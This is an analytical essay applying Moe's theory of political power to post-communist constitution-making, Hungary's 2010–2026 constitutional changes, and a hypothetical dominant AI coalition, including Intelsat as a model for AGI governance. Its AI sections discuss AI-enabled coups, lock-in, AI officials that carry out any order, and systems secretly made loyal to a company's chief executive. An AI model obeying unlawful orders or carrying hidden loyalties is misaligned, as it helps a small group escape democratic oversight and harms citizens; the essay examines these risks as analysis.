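Russell Hardin, whom Moe cited against the idea of a social contract, argued in "Why a Constitution?" (1989) that a constitution works by coordinating people, which requires neither agreement nor a conqueror. A contract usually relies on an outside body to punish cheats, but nobody stands outside a constitution to enforce it. It is more like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Once most people follow it, each person does better by following it too than by resisting alone, whether or not he ever agreed to it. Getting everyone to switch to another constitution at the same time is very difficult.

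Suppose a citizen gets 3 a year under a constitution he dislikes. If he resists and enough others join him, they will replace it with a better one and he will get 6. If too few join, he will go to prison and get −5. Resisting is worthwhile only if he sees at least an 8 in 11 chance (about 73 percent) that enough others will join. Every citizen could prefer the alternative and still obey, because none can be confident that enough others will resist.

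This is a serious rival to Moe's account. If people obey because other people obey, it may be wrong to look for a winner who forced them. After an old state collapses, there might be only one set of rules that people could agree on quickly. Some of them would have preferred different rules, but nobody took a better option away from them, and all could be better off than in the disorder that would otherwise have followed.

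However, Knight's objection to theories based on shared benefits applies here too. Coordination doesn't explain which constitution people get, and they care a great deal about who may vote, who owns the land and how easily they can remove a president. If a group with an army announces its own rules first and everyone expects everyone else to obey, Hardin can explain why the rules last, and Moe why they favour that group.

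Moe says that the state's police powers back the winners' decisions, but he doesn't explain why the police obey. Hardin's explanation is that a policeman who thinks his colleagues will follow orders has good reason to follow them himself. Public authority, including the prison sentence in the example, therefore depends on coordination among the people who enforce it. Moe lists a later book by Hardin among works that take some aspect of power seriously. We can test whether a particular constitution was imposed in the same way as we tested the haulage bill, by asking whether a different one would have had enough support if nobody had blocked it.

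### Designing a job for the favourite

When communism collapsed in Europe and the Soviet Union, more than twenty countries had to decide how powerful to make their presidents. Timothy Frye's *A Politics of Institutional Choice* (1997) used 24 of them to test theories of how politicians choose institutions. He argued that differences in presidential power depended on the bargaining power of the electoral favourite, the politician most likely to win the presidency, and on how uncertain the election result was.

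The reasoning resembles the calculation about independent judges. Suppose a strong presidency is worth 10 to the side that wins it and 0 to the other side, while a weak one is worth 7 to the winner and 4 to the loser. A favourite with an 80 percent chance of winning averages 8 with a strong presidency and 6.4 with a weak one, so he wants it strong. His rival averages 2 with a strong presidency and 4.6 with a weak one, so he wants it weak. The result depends on who has more influence over the drafting. If each has an even chance of winning, both average 5 with a strong presidency and 5.5 with a weak one, so both prefer to limit the office. Frye found that high uncertainty made politicians hedge in this way. He also concluded that they understood their own interests well, even in the confusion of the time.

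Frye looked more closely at four decisions: Russia in 1991 and 1993, Estonia in 1992, and Belarus in 1994. Belarus shows the risk of designing an office one expects to hold. Its prime minister, Vyacheslav Kebich, was the favourite for the new presidency, but Alexander Lukashenko won it and soon began adding to its powers.

Russia in 1993 was closer to the lawless conditions Moe had in mind. Goodnow (2013) writes in *Post-Soviet Super-Presidentialism* that the much-amended Soviet-era constitution called the parliament "the highest body of state power" but also made the president head of the executive. The president and parliament each accused the other of breaking the constitution. President Boris Yeltsin won because the army backed him, and the new constitution concentrated power in the presidency.

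Goodnow compared Russia with Ukraine to find out why strong presidencies last. She argued that politicians' views on presidential power depended on their own chances of holding it. In Ukraine, a split between two large ethnic and linguistic groups kept the rival camps fairly even. Ukrainian politicians moved power to the parliament in 2004 and back to the president in 2010. On a scale of parliamentary strength from 0 to 1, Ukraine scored 0.5 under its 1996 constitution, 0.59 after the 2004 change and 0.5 again after 2010. Russia scored 0.44. Its minorities were too varied and scattered to form a single opposition, so nobody could seriously challenge the president's camp.

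*Changes in Post-Communist Presidential Power*, a preliminary paper (Frye 1999), examined what happened after the first round of decisions. Presidents gained formal powers during 9 of 22 administrations in 11 countries, and in 7 of the 9 the increase was dramatic. Frye argues that market reforms made a few people rich, including factory managers, financiers and exporters of natural resources. Where courts and parties were too weak to protect their new property, these people had reason to back a stronger president who would protect it. In return for their money and friendly press coverage, he could make their property rights more secure. This is close to Moe's account of a group that uses public authority to keep its gains, except that here the group protected itself by strengthening an office that someone else would hold.

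These studies support Moe's view that founders design institutions for their own advantage. They offer less evidence on whether outsiders lost, because they compare the powers of presidents and parliaments rather than the welfare of citizens. Frye noted that political and civil rights often suffered after presidents gained power. But Frye (2012) later warned, in *In From the Cold*, that it is hard to prove that rules cause such results when powerful people choose the rules. A politician strong enough to create a powerful presidency for himself might have weakened his opponents' rights anyway.

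### Hungary's two-thirds rule

Many founders do have public authority. They write a new constitution under an old one that includes rules for replacing it, and Moe's argument about agencies then applies with little change. In Hungary, for example, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally, the KDNP, won about 53 percent of the vote in 2010 and just over two-thirds of the seats in the single-chamber parliament. Two-thirds was enough to adopt a constitution, and in 2011 they passed theirs, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44, while the Socialists and the greens stayed away.

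Since the end of communism, Hungary had required a two-thirds vote for laws on certain basic subjects, such as elections and the courts. The legal scholar Beáta Bakó explains in *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that this rule was originally meant to make parties compromise. Fidesz kept these laws, renamed them "cardinal laws" and extended them to ordinary policy, such as pensions and some taxes. They came to cover about 35 areas, by one count (Gizińska, 2026, *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*).

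Moe and Caldwell expected formal protection to be of little use in a parliamentary system. Fidesz made it useful by raising the majority its successors would need to repeal a law. In today's 199-seat parliament, changing a two-thirds law takes 133 votes, so 67 members can block it. A government with 110 seats could run the country but not change these laws.

Officials with long terms added further protection. Judges of the Constitutional Court served for 12 years, and the heads of the Supreme Court and the judicial administration for nine. A three-member Fiscal Council could also refuse to approve a national budget that would push public debt above 50 percent of national income, or increase debt already above that level, according to the law firm CMS's *Hungarian government proposes constitutional amendments*. If parliament had no budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve it.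 A few people Fidesz had chosen might therefore have brought down a government that had just beaten it.

In de Figueiredo's insulation game, a dominant party uses such devices only if it gives up very little by doing so, and Fidesz gave up hardly anything. A party with two-thirds of the seats can change a two-thirds law whenever it likes, and the officials with long terms were Fidesz's own appointees. Fidesz also added protection as defeat came closer. A few months before the 2026 election, when the opposition party Tisza led the polls by about ten points, parliament voted 134 to 49 to strengthen the president's position, according to the German broadcaster DW. President Tamás Sulyok had himself raised the possibility of a new government removing him early.

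Fidesz had also changed the voting system to help the largest party. It abolished the second round in local constituencies, so a candidate could win with less than half the vote. It also gave the winning candidates' parties extra votes towards their share of the remaining seats. Bakó writes that Fidesz did not anticipate that it might stop being the largest party. Uitz reports in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* that in April 2026 Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats with 53 percent of the vote. Like Kebich in Belarus, Fidesz had created an advantage for the expected winner and then lost it to an opponent. If seats had matched votes exactly, Tisza would have had about 105, which is 28 short of two-thirds. People might have voted differently under another system, but Fidesz's voting rules probably helped Tisza reach two-thirds and so overcome the rules Fidesz had written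 to protect itself if it lost.

### What the new government could change

With 141 seats, Tisza could change anything. Parliament amended the constitution in June and again in July 2026:

| What Fidesz had put in place | What the amendments did |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds laws in about 35 areas | Moved taxes, public finances, state assets, pension rules and other subjects to ordinary law |
| 12-year terms on the Constitutional Court, with limits on its review of tax and budget laws | Cut terms to nine years, made judges retire at 70 and removed the limits on review |
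| A president whom parliament elected in 2024 | Ended his term early |
| A Fiscal Council that could block the budget | Abolished its veto |
| A constitutional basis for an office to protect national sovereignty | Removed it |
| Foundations holding state assets | Returned the assets to the state if a foundation closes |

The last item involved a good deal of property. Republika's *Унгарскиот парламент го ограничи максималниот мандат на премиерот на осум години* counts 34 such foundations, which together control 21 universities. Moving public property into bodies that a later government can't easily control is another way to keep gains after losing office. It resembles the large early subsidy that a parliamentary government might pay the hauliers.

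András Baka, a former head of the Supreme Court whose term Fidesz cut short in 2011, gives an explanation very like Moe's. In Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*, he says that Fidesz appointed officials such as Sulyok so that the old system would survive an electoral defeat. He thinks the new government's methods would be unacceptable in a normal state under the rule of law, but are justified here if they lead to a new constitutional order.

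The amendments also imposed losses on the other side. The June amendment barred anyone who had been prime minister for eight years from holding the post again, which ruled out Orbán. The July amendment limited members of parliament to 12 years, so 22 of Fidesz's 52 members cannot stand at the next election. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reported that it passed by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz and the KDNP refusing to vote. Sulyok had five days to sign the amendment, which ended his term. If he refused, the government planned to have parliament remove him and let the speaker sign in his place.

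Human Rights Watch and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee agreed that undoing Fidesz's changes was a legitimate aim. But they warned, in Gizińska's summary, that dismissing a president by a one-off amendment would let any later majority of the same size cut short any term of office it disliked. Fidesz called the amendment revenge and organised protests, but could not stop it. Hardin's account helps to explain why. For 15 years Hungarian officials had acted on whatever two-thirds of parliament decided, and each could expect the others to do so again.

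Some of Tisza's choices are harder to explain by a wish to keep power. It restored the Constitutional Court's right to examine tax and budget laws, including Tisza's own. A party that wanted to lock in its policies would also have kept the long list of laws that need a two-thirds majority to change, and rewritten those laws. By moving taxes to ordinary law, Tisza allowed a future Fidesz government with a simple majority of 100 seats to reverse its tax policy. But Tisza presents the July amendment as temporary, until it can adopt a new constitution after public consultation.

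In July Tisza also said it wanted to make a two-thirds majority harder to win, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). This would limit Tisza if it stayed in power and protect its opponents from another landslide. But if Tisza uses its 141 seats to write the new constitution before making such majorities rarer, its own constitution will also be harder to undo. Bakó suggests requiring voters to confirm constitutional changes in a referendum. If Tisza applied that rule to its own constitution as well as to later changes, its opponents would at least have a chance to defeat the constitution before it bound them.

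## What rules would a dominant AI coalition write?

We have to infer what Moe's theory implies for AI. Neither of his two articles on power is about AI, and he wrote both long before AI systems could do much of an office worker's job.

A dominant AI coalition is a group of firms and officials that controls the strongest AI systems and can make rules binding on others. The officials matter as much as the technology because they supply the public authority on which Moe's argument depends. A company with the best AI system still has to obey the law, and it has no authority of its own to make rules for others.

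They might win that authority in an ordinary election or seize it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state. People who seize power have usually needed help from many others, and AI systems could do that work instead.

Suppose the coalition takes the ordinary route, and three AI companies persuade a majority of legislators to create an agency that licenses the development of very powerful systems. The agency may prevent accidents that would hurt everybody, as the flood barrier did, or turn down the companies' competitors, as the haulage agency did, and it could easily do both. Moe's four steps apply in the same way, except that many of the losers may live abroad. Unlike a customer who pays too much for haulage, a foreign worker who loses his job to the licensed systems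 can't vote against the government that allowed it.

### Would the coalition share its lead?

Moe's theory predicts that a coalition will protect its rules if it fears losing power. De Figueiredo added that a side confident of winning will give up little to protect its own programmes or to keep the peace with rivals. The theory has to be extended to cover AI, because the coalition could lose its position if its officials lose an election or if its companies fall behind a competitor. The insiders may therefore disagree. For example, a company whose rival is three months behind might want protective rules that a government with a safe majority considers unnecessary.

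The same reasoning applies to sharing. Suppose a leading country can keep its AI systems to itself or run them jointly with other countries. If it acts alone, it gets 10 in the first period. In the second, it gets 10 if it is still ahead and 2 if a rival has overtaken it. A joint project gives it 8 in the first period and 7 in the second, whoever is ahead. If s is the chance that it keeps its lead, acting alone is worth 12 + 8s and the joint project is worth 15. Sharing is better only if s is below 3/8, or about 38 percent.

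That assumes a rival who pulled ahead would respect the agreement. If there is only a 50 percent chance that it would, and the country gets 2 when the rival breaks the agreement, the joint project is worth 12.5 + 2.5s. Sharing is then worthwhile only if s is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. The leader's own promise is doubtful too, because a leader still ahead in the second period can leave the project and take 10 instead of 7.

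### Could AI make the rules last longer?

A coalition sure of its lead might still protect its rules if doing so were easy. Fidesz did this when it held two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, and AI could make it even easier.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could make institutions last far longer than any that people have run. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match skilled people at almost all intellectual work. Human institutions drift because their members retire, die or disagree about what the founders wanted, whereas engineers can copy software exactly and check the copies against one another. A group that controlled AGI could therefore set out its aims in detail and have AI systems pursue them for a very long time, provided nobody else was strong enough to overthrow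 it.

In Moe's account, founders who wanted to protect an agency had to choose between rigid rules and staff who used their own judgement. The hauliers' limit of 500 licences, for example, bound friendly officials as well as hostile ones. An AI system that understood why the founders wanted the limit could raise it in a boom and lower it in a slump. The founders would then lose little by protecting the agency. In de Figueiredo's insulation game, even the dominant side protects its programme when protection reduces the programme's value by only 5 percent.

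AI might also have prevented what happened at the Federal Trade Commission, where the statute stayed the same but judges reinterpreted the Constitution. If AI systems had decided such cases by the founders' reading, new appointments to the Court would not have mattered.

However, somebody has to decide which systems an agency uses. A president who wants to replace thousands of professional staff may need years, but he might be able to order new software in a day. An agency run by AI could therefore be easier to redirect than one run by people, unless its founders controlled who could alter the systems. To make their rules last, the founders would have to keep control of the computers and the people with access to them. They would also need systems that reliably keep to their original aims, which developers can't yet guarantee.

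### Officials who cannot refuse

An agency normally rests on two agreements. In the second, legislators must offer the agency's staff terms they will accept. Moe treats this need for acceptance as fundamental to any relationship between a principal and an agent. If AI systems do the agency's work, the legislators no longer need anyone to accept their terms, and much of the second agreement lapses. Moe does not draw this conclusion, but it fits Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's claim that a leader with AI would depend on fewer people.

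Suppose a government orders an agency to shut down an opposition newspaper, and the agency needs 60 of its 100 officers to carry out the order. If half of them refuse, the order fails. If the government had first replaced 20 officers with AI systems that obey every order, it would have had those 20 and half of the remaining 80 officers, enough to carry out the order.

The real effect could be larger. In Hardin's account, a policeman obeys partly because he expects his colleagues to obey. An officer who knows that 20 posts will carry out any order has less reason to think his refusal will matter, so some who would have refused may obey.

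The coalition would still need people to build and repair the systems, and they could refuse. Developers could also design systems to reject unlawful orders, a safeguard of the kind Davidson and his colleagues recommend. But the coalition would then need agreement from a few engineers at a few companies instead of from thousands of officials.

The insiders would also find it harder to trust one another. Davidson and his colleagues discuss the danger that a company supplying the government's AI systems might secretly make them loyal to its own chief executive. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast thought that legislators write procedures for an agency partly because each fears that the others will steer it toward their own goals. By the same reasoning, members of an AI coalition should insist on the right to inspect one another's systems, whether or not they care about outsiders.

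### People whose work nobody needs

Knight explained unequal rules by differences in what each side would get if bargaining failed. AI could change what anyone who works for a living would get in that case. Suppose owners and workers divide what they produce together. As in the example of the landlord and the villagers, each side gets what it would have without an agreement, plus half of what remains.

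| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total if they agree | 100 | 300 |
| Owners without an agreement | 20 | 280 |
| Workers without an agreement | 10 | 0 |
| Owners' result | 55 | 290 |
| Workers' result | 45 | 10 |

The economy has tripled, but the workers have lost more than three-quarters of their income because the owners hardly need them. In Knight's terms, the owners can now insist on almost any rule.

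The workers may still be able to vote. If they elect a government that taxes the owners 60 and gives the money to the workers, the workers will have 70, more than they had before AI. Moe's theory allows for this, since public authority can reverse private inequality. The workers are in real trouble only if the coalition that owns the AI systems also controls the government.

A dominant AI coalition would have less reason to restrain itself than Olson's stationary bandit, who needed his subjects to keep producing. If machines produce the same amount however the subjects live, the coalition can take nearly everything from them. This also weakens Levi's argument that rulers adopt legitimate institutions to make taxpayers half-willing to pay.

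All this assumes that a few people control the systems. If the workers had their own AI and could produce 60 with it, they would not accept less than 60. So how badly outsiders do may depend less on how capable AI becomes than on who can use it without permission.

### Could the coalition afford to pay everyone?

An optimist might reply that AI will create enough wealth for the winners to compensate the losers easily. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar make a related argument about countries in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think larger gains could make America's allies more willing to accept terms that favour the United States, because even a small share of the benefits would be worth an enormous amount.

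Suppose AI brings a coalition 1,000 and costs outsiders 25. The coalition could pay them 50, which would leave them 25 better off and take only 5 percent of its gain. The cost of arranging a payment, which prevented a deal in the haulage example, would hardly matter. So great wealth removes one of Moe's reasons for thinking that losers go uncompensated.

His other reason still applies. A coalition that doesn't need the outsiders' consent is 50 richer if it pays them nothing. It may pay anyway, because people with 1,000 may hardly miss 50, and even mild concern for others could be enough. But the outsiders would have to rely on every future leader of the coalition to feel the same concern.

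The coalition might also fear that some kinds of payment would give outsiders more bargaining power. Busch and Muthoo's landlord refused land reform because villagers with land could have bargained harder over wages. Similarly, an AI coalition might hand out money and free services but refuse to give anyone a share in the AI systems. Outsiders could then live well, but the coalition could stop their support at any time.

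It is hard to say who would enforce a promise to keep paying. Courts can order a payment, but the coalition's own systems might be responsible for carrying out the order. Voters can punish a government only if elections remain free, and a strike does little when nobody needs the strikers' labor. Forethought's paper leaves open whether anyone could enforce a commitment after one member of an international project had gained a decisive strategic advantage. Great wealth makes a promise of compensation easier to afford, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to enforce payment.

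According to Forethought, the United States depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, a Dutch company, for parts of the chip supply chain that nobody else can currently provide. That dependence could end if the United States built up its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. Taiwan and the Netherlands would therefore do better to demand a lasting share of control while the coalition still needs them than to accept a promise of payment after the chips have arrived, which would be worth much less to them.

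### Promises made before anyone is ahead

Companies might be more willing to promise to share while nobody knows who will win. Suppose five companies compete for a prize of 1,000. Each could promise to keep 500 if it wins and divide the rest equally among the four losers, who would get 125 each. Suppose a company values an amount of money at its square root, so that the first hundred matters more than the last. Winning and keeping everything is then worth 31.6, winning and keeping half is worth 22.4, and a loser's payment is worth 11.2.

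If all five companies have an equal chance of winning, the promise is worth an average of 13.4 to each, compared with 6.3 if the winner keeps everything, so they should all sign. But a company whose chance of winning rises above about 55 percent would do better to refuse. An agreement is therefore easiest to reach before one company pulls clearly ahead. Frye found similar hedging among the politicians who designed new presidencies after communism.

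Once the race is over, the winner would rather keep 1,000 than 500. The companies could write the promise into law or into contracts that existing courts enforce. This might bind a winner that is rich but still subject to the courts, but it would not bind one that had become stronger than the state.

The promise also covers only the five companies. Their customers and the workers they displace get nothing from it unless the companies choose to include them. Moe made the same point about Przeworski's pacts between rival groups.

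### How the United States shared its satellites

In the 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and chose to share control of them. MacAskill and Hadshar propose the resulting organisation, Intelsat, as a model for developing AGI. Intelsat built and ran a global satellite network from 1964 and was publicly owned until 2001.

Forethought reports that the United States could have built a network alone. It committed to an international system without consulting other countries or facing substantial pressure from them. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race with the Soviet Union, and his government hoped to win influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, from building a private network that would mainly serve rich countries. A global system would also need radio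 frequencies and ground stations abroad, which required other countries' agreement.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They decided to negotiate together for the best terms they could get, hoping for access to American technology and a say in how the system was run. The United States insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia as well, to balance the European bloc. It kept developing countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to want one vote for each country.

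Members instead had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent, but the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives it as 61.0. The higher figure fits the other rules better. Countries that joined later could together hold no more than 17 percent, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. If newcomers took the full 17 percent, a 61.0 percent share would fall to 50.6, still a majority, but a 60.1 percent share would fall to 49.9.

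 The treaty lists nineteen members in all. The British share was 8.4, the French and West German shares were 6.1 each, and the other fifteen members had smaller shares. The members' committee tried to act unanimously and usually did. When it failed, the rules for a proposal that the United States supported were these:

| Subject | Votes needed besides America's | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|
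| Ordinary decisions | None | Nobody else needed |
| Fourteen important subjects | 12.5 | At least one European member |
| Some of those subjects, after 60 days | 8.5 | Canada, Australia and Japan together |

The last row covered the choice of satellites for global coverage, along with budgets, contracts and launches for the first stages of the system. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. The Europeans had 30.5, so together they could delay these decisions for 60 days. After that, the United States could go ahead with the other three. Nothing could pass without the United States, because everyone else had only 39 votes.

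### Did the allies gain?

Intelsat fits the cooperative theory better than a haulage agency does. Governments joined by signing a treaty, and any member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed. No amendment to the operating agreement could make a member pay more without its consent. Members owned the satellites in proportion to what they had paid, and could use inventions from the project without paying royalties.

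But the United States also limited what the others could do outside the system. The treaty allowed members to use those inventions only for Intelsat's own satellites and related equipment, and it exempted launch technology from the sharing rules. According to Forethought's timeline, a 1965 American directive prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites in the United States. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. A European government was free to leave Intelsat, but putting a replacement into orbit would have been very hard.

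Forethought concludes that the project brought major benefits to America's allies compared with the United States acting alone. That comparison helps explain why they joined, but Moe would also compare their position with the old status quo. Some European governments wanted to protect their cable and radio networks to their colonies, and satellites threatened those networks whether or not Europe joined. This resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power. The Europeans may still have gained overall, if better communications were worth more to them than the old networks.

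The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that countries disagree over global communications mainly because they want different shares of the benefits, and that their relative power helps determine who gets what. Moe objects that in Krasner's analysis power only decides how to divide the gains, so every country that cooperates still comes out ahead. Intelsat's voting rules fit Krasner's description well, but the ban on rival launches fits Moe's better because it took away an option that other countries might have preferred.

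### Why the United States gave up its majority

The 1964 treaty was an interim agreement. It required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which were to give every member a chance to influence general policy. Forethought explains that the United States accepted these terms in exchange for early control. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to bargain again when they were stronger. The Americans cared most about the first decisions, especially the choice of satellites that stay above one point on the earth. These satellites suited poorer countries because the ground stations were cheaper.

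The permanent arrangements were meant to take effect by the start of 1970 but did so only in February 1973. The interim rules continued until then, so the United States kept its majority for three more years. The new rules capped its vote at 40 percent, however much it used the system. They gave each country one vote in a new assembly, created a procedure for approving separate systems, and transferred management from Comsat, the American company that had run the network, to Intelsat itself by 1979.

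By the mid-1980s Comsat's share of Intelsat had fallen to 23 percent, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*, and Intelsat had 109 members. Levy's *INTELSAT* (1975) attributes the move away from a single global agency to the interplay of technology and politics. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables gave rich countries alternatives to Intelsat. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* describes substantial private competition by the late 1980s.

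This history fits the calculation about sharing, in which a leader that expects to be overtaken gives up some control in return for a secure place later. But the United States also wanted prestige and needed ground stations abroad, so the case is not a clean test. American support faded when those reasons did. Intelsat's rules barred it from charging poor countries more than rich ones, so competition in rich countries lowered prices everywhere. This helped poor countries, which had no part in the original bargain. But rich countries came to see less benefit in Intelsat, and the end of the Cold War removed America's reason to court the others. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

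### Would the same bargain work for AGI?

Forethought suggests that an AGI project could copy Intelsat's weighted votes, its special majorities for important decisions and its interim agreement. A few founding members might have full access to the technology and a larger group limited access. MacAskill and Hadshar offer this as a practical design if governments decide to centralise AGI development, but they don't claim that such a project would be desirable.

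They recognise that the United States might refuse the 1964 bargain if it expected its lead to grow. AI systems that help to design their successors could make the lead grow, since the country with the best systems would also improve them fastest. In the earlier calculation, a leader with a 90 percent chance of staying ahead gets 19.2 by acting alone and 15 by sharing. Such a leader would share only if it needed something from its allies, as the United States does now with chips.

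AGI would also make the promise to revise the rules later harder to trust. Intelsat's satellites carried telephone calls and television, and gave the United States no direct way to force its partners to accept the old voting rules. Forethought expects AGI to matter much more militarily. A leader that controlled it might refuse to renegotiate when the date came, with nobody able to object effectively.

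MacAskill's later proposal, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, addresses part of this problem. He wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice. He also wants it to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, and to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. He is not confident in all the details.

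The monopoly makes the initial voting rules much more important. Intelsat's members gained influence partly because they could eventually build their own satellites, and customers could later switch to competitors. If nobody outside the project may develop AGI, a dissatisfied member can leave but can't start its own AGI project. Moe's theory suggests that the other members should therefore care less about their right to withdraw than about what they could still block if the leading country broke the rules.

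### The rules of 2026

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors for AI, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and covers only those who signed it, so it looks more like cooperation than coercion. It could still involve agenda control if the companies signed it to discourage legislators from passing a binding law. To show this, we would need evidence that such a law would otherwise have had enough votes, as the bill for more haulage licences did.

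In California, two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed SB 813 and AB 1405. This resembles the hauliers' support for licensing, but the companies may instead think the measures will make AI safer, or accept them for fear of something stricter. Moe's theory would gain support if the measures cost smaller competitors more than they cost their backers, and if the backers had asked for the provisions that caused the difference.

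Illinois's SB 315 is harder to reconcile with the idea of a dominant coalition writing rules for everyone else, because it puts audit duties on the largest developers, whereas the hauliers' agency burdened newcomers. The duties might still help the biggest companies a little. A 5 million dollar audit is trivial for a company with revenue of 10 billion, but a serious expense for one with revenue of 50 million that has just grown large enough to need it. Even so, a coalition that could write any rules it liked would probably have chosen a cheaper way to hold back its competitors.

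A coalition with enough support in Congress could ask for a national law that overrode duties like those in Illinois. If the law also set weak requirements for the coalition's members and strict ones for newcomers, a later Congress would find those requirements hard to change because of the same veto points that once protected the hauliers' agency.
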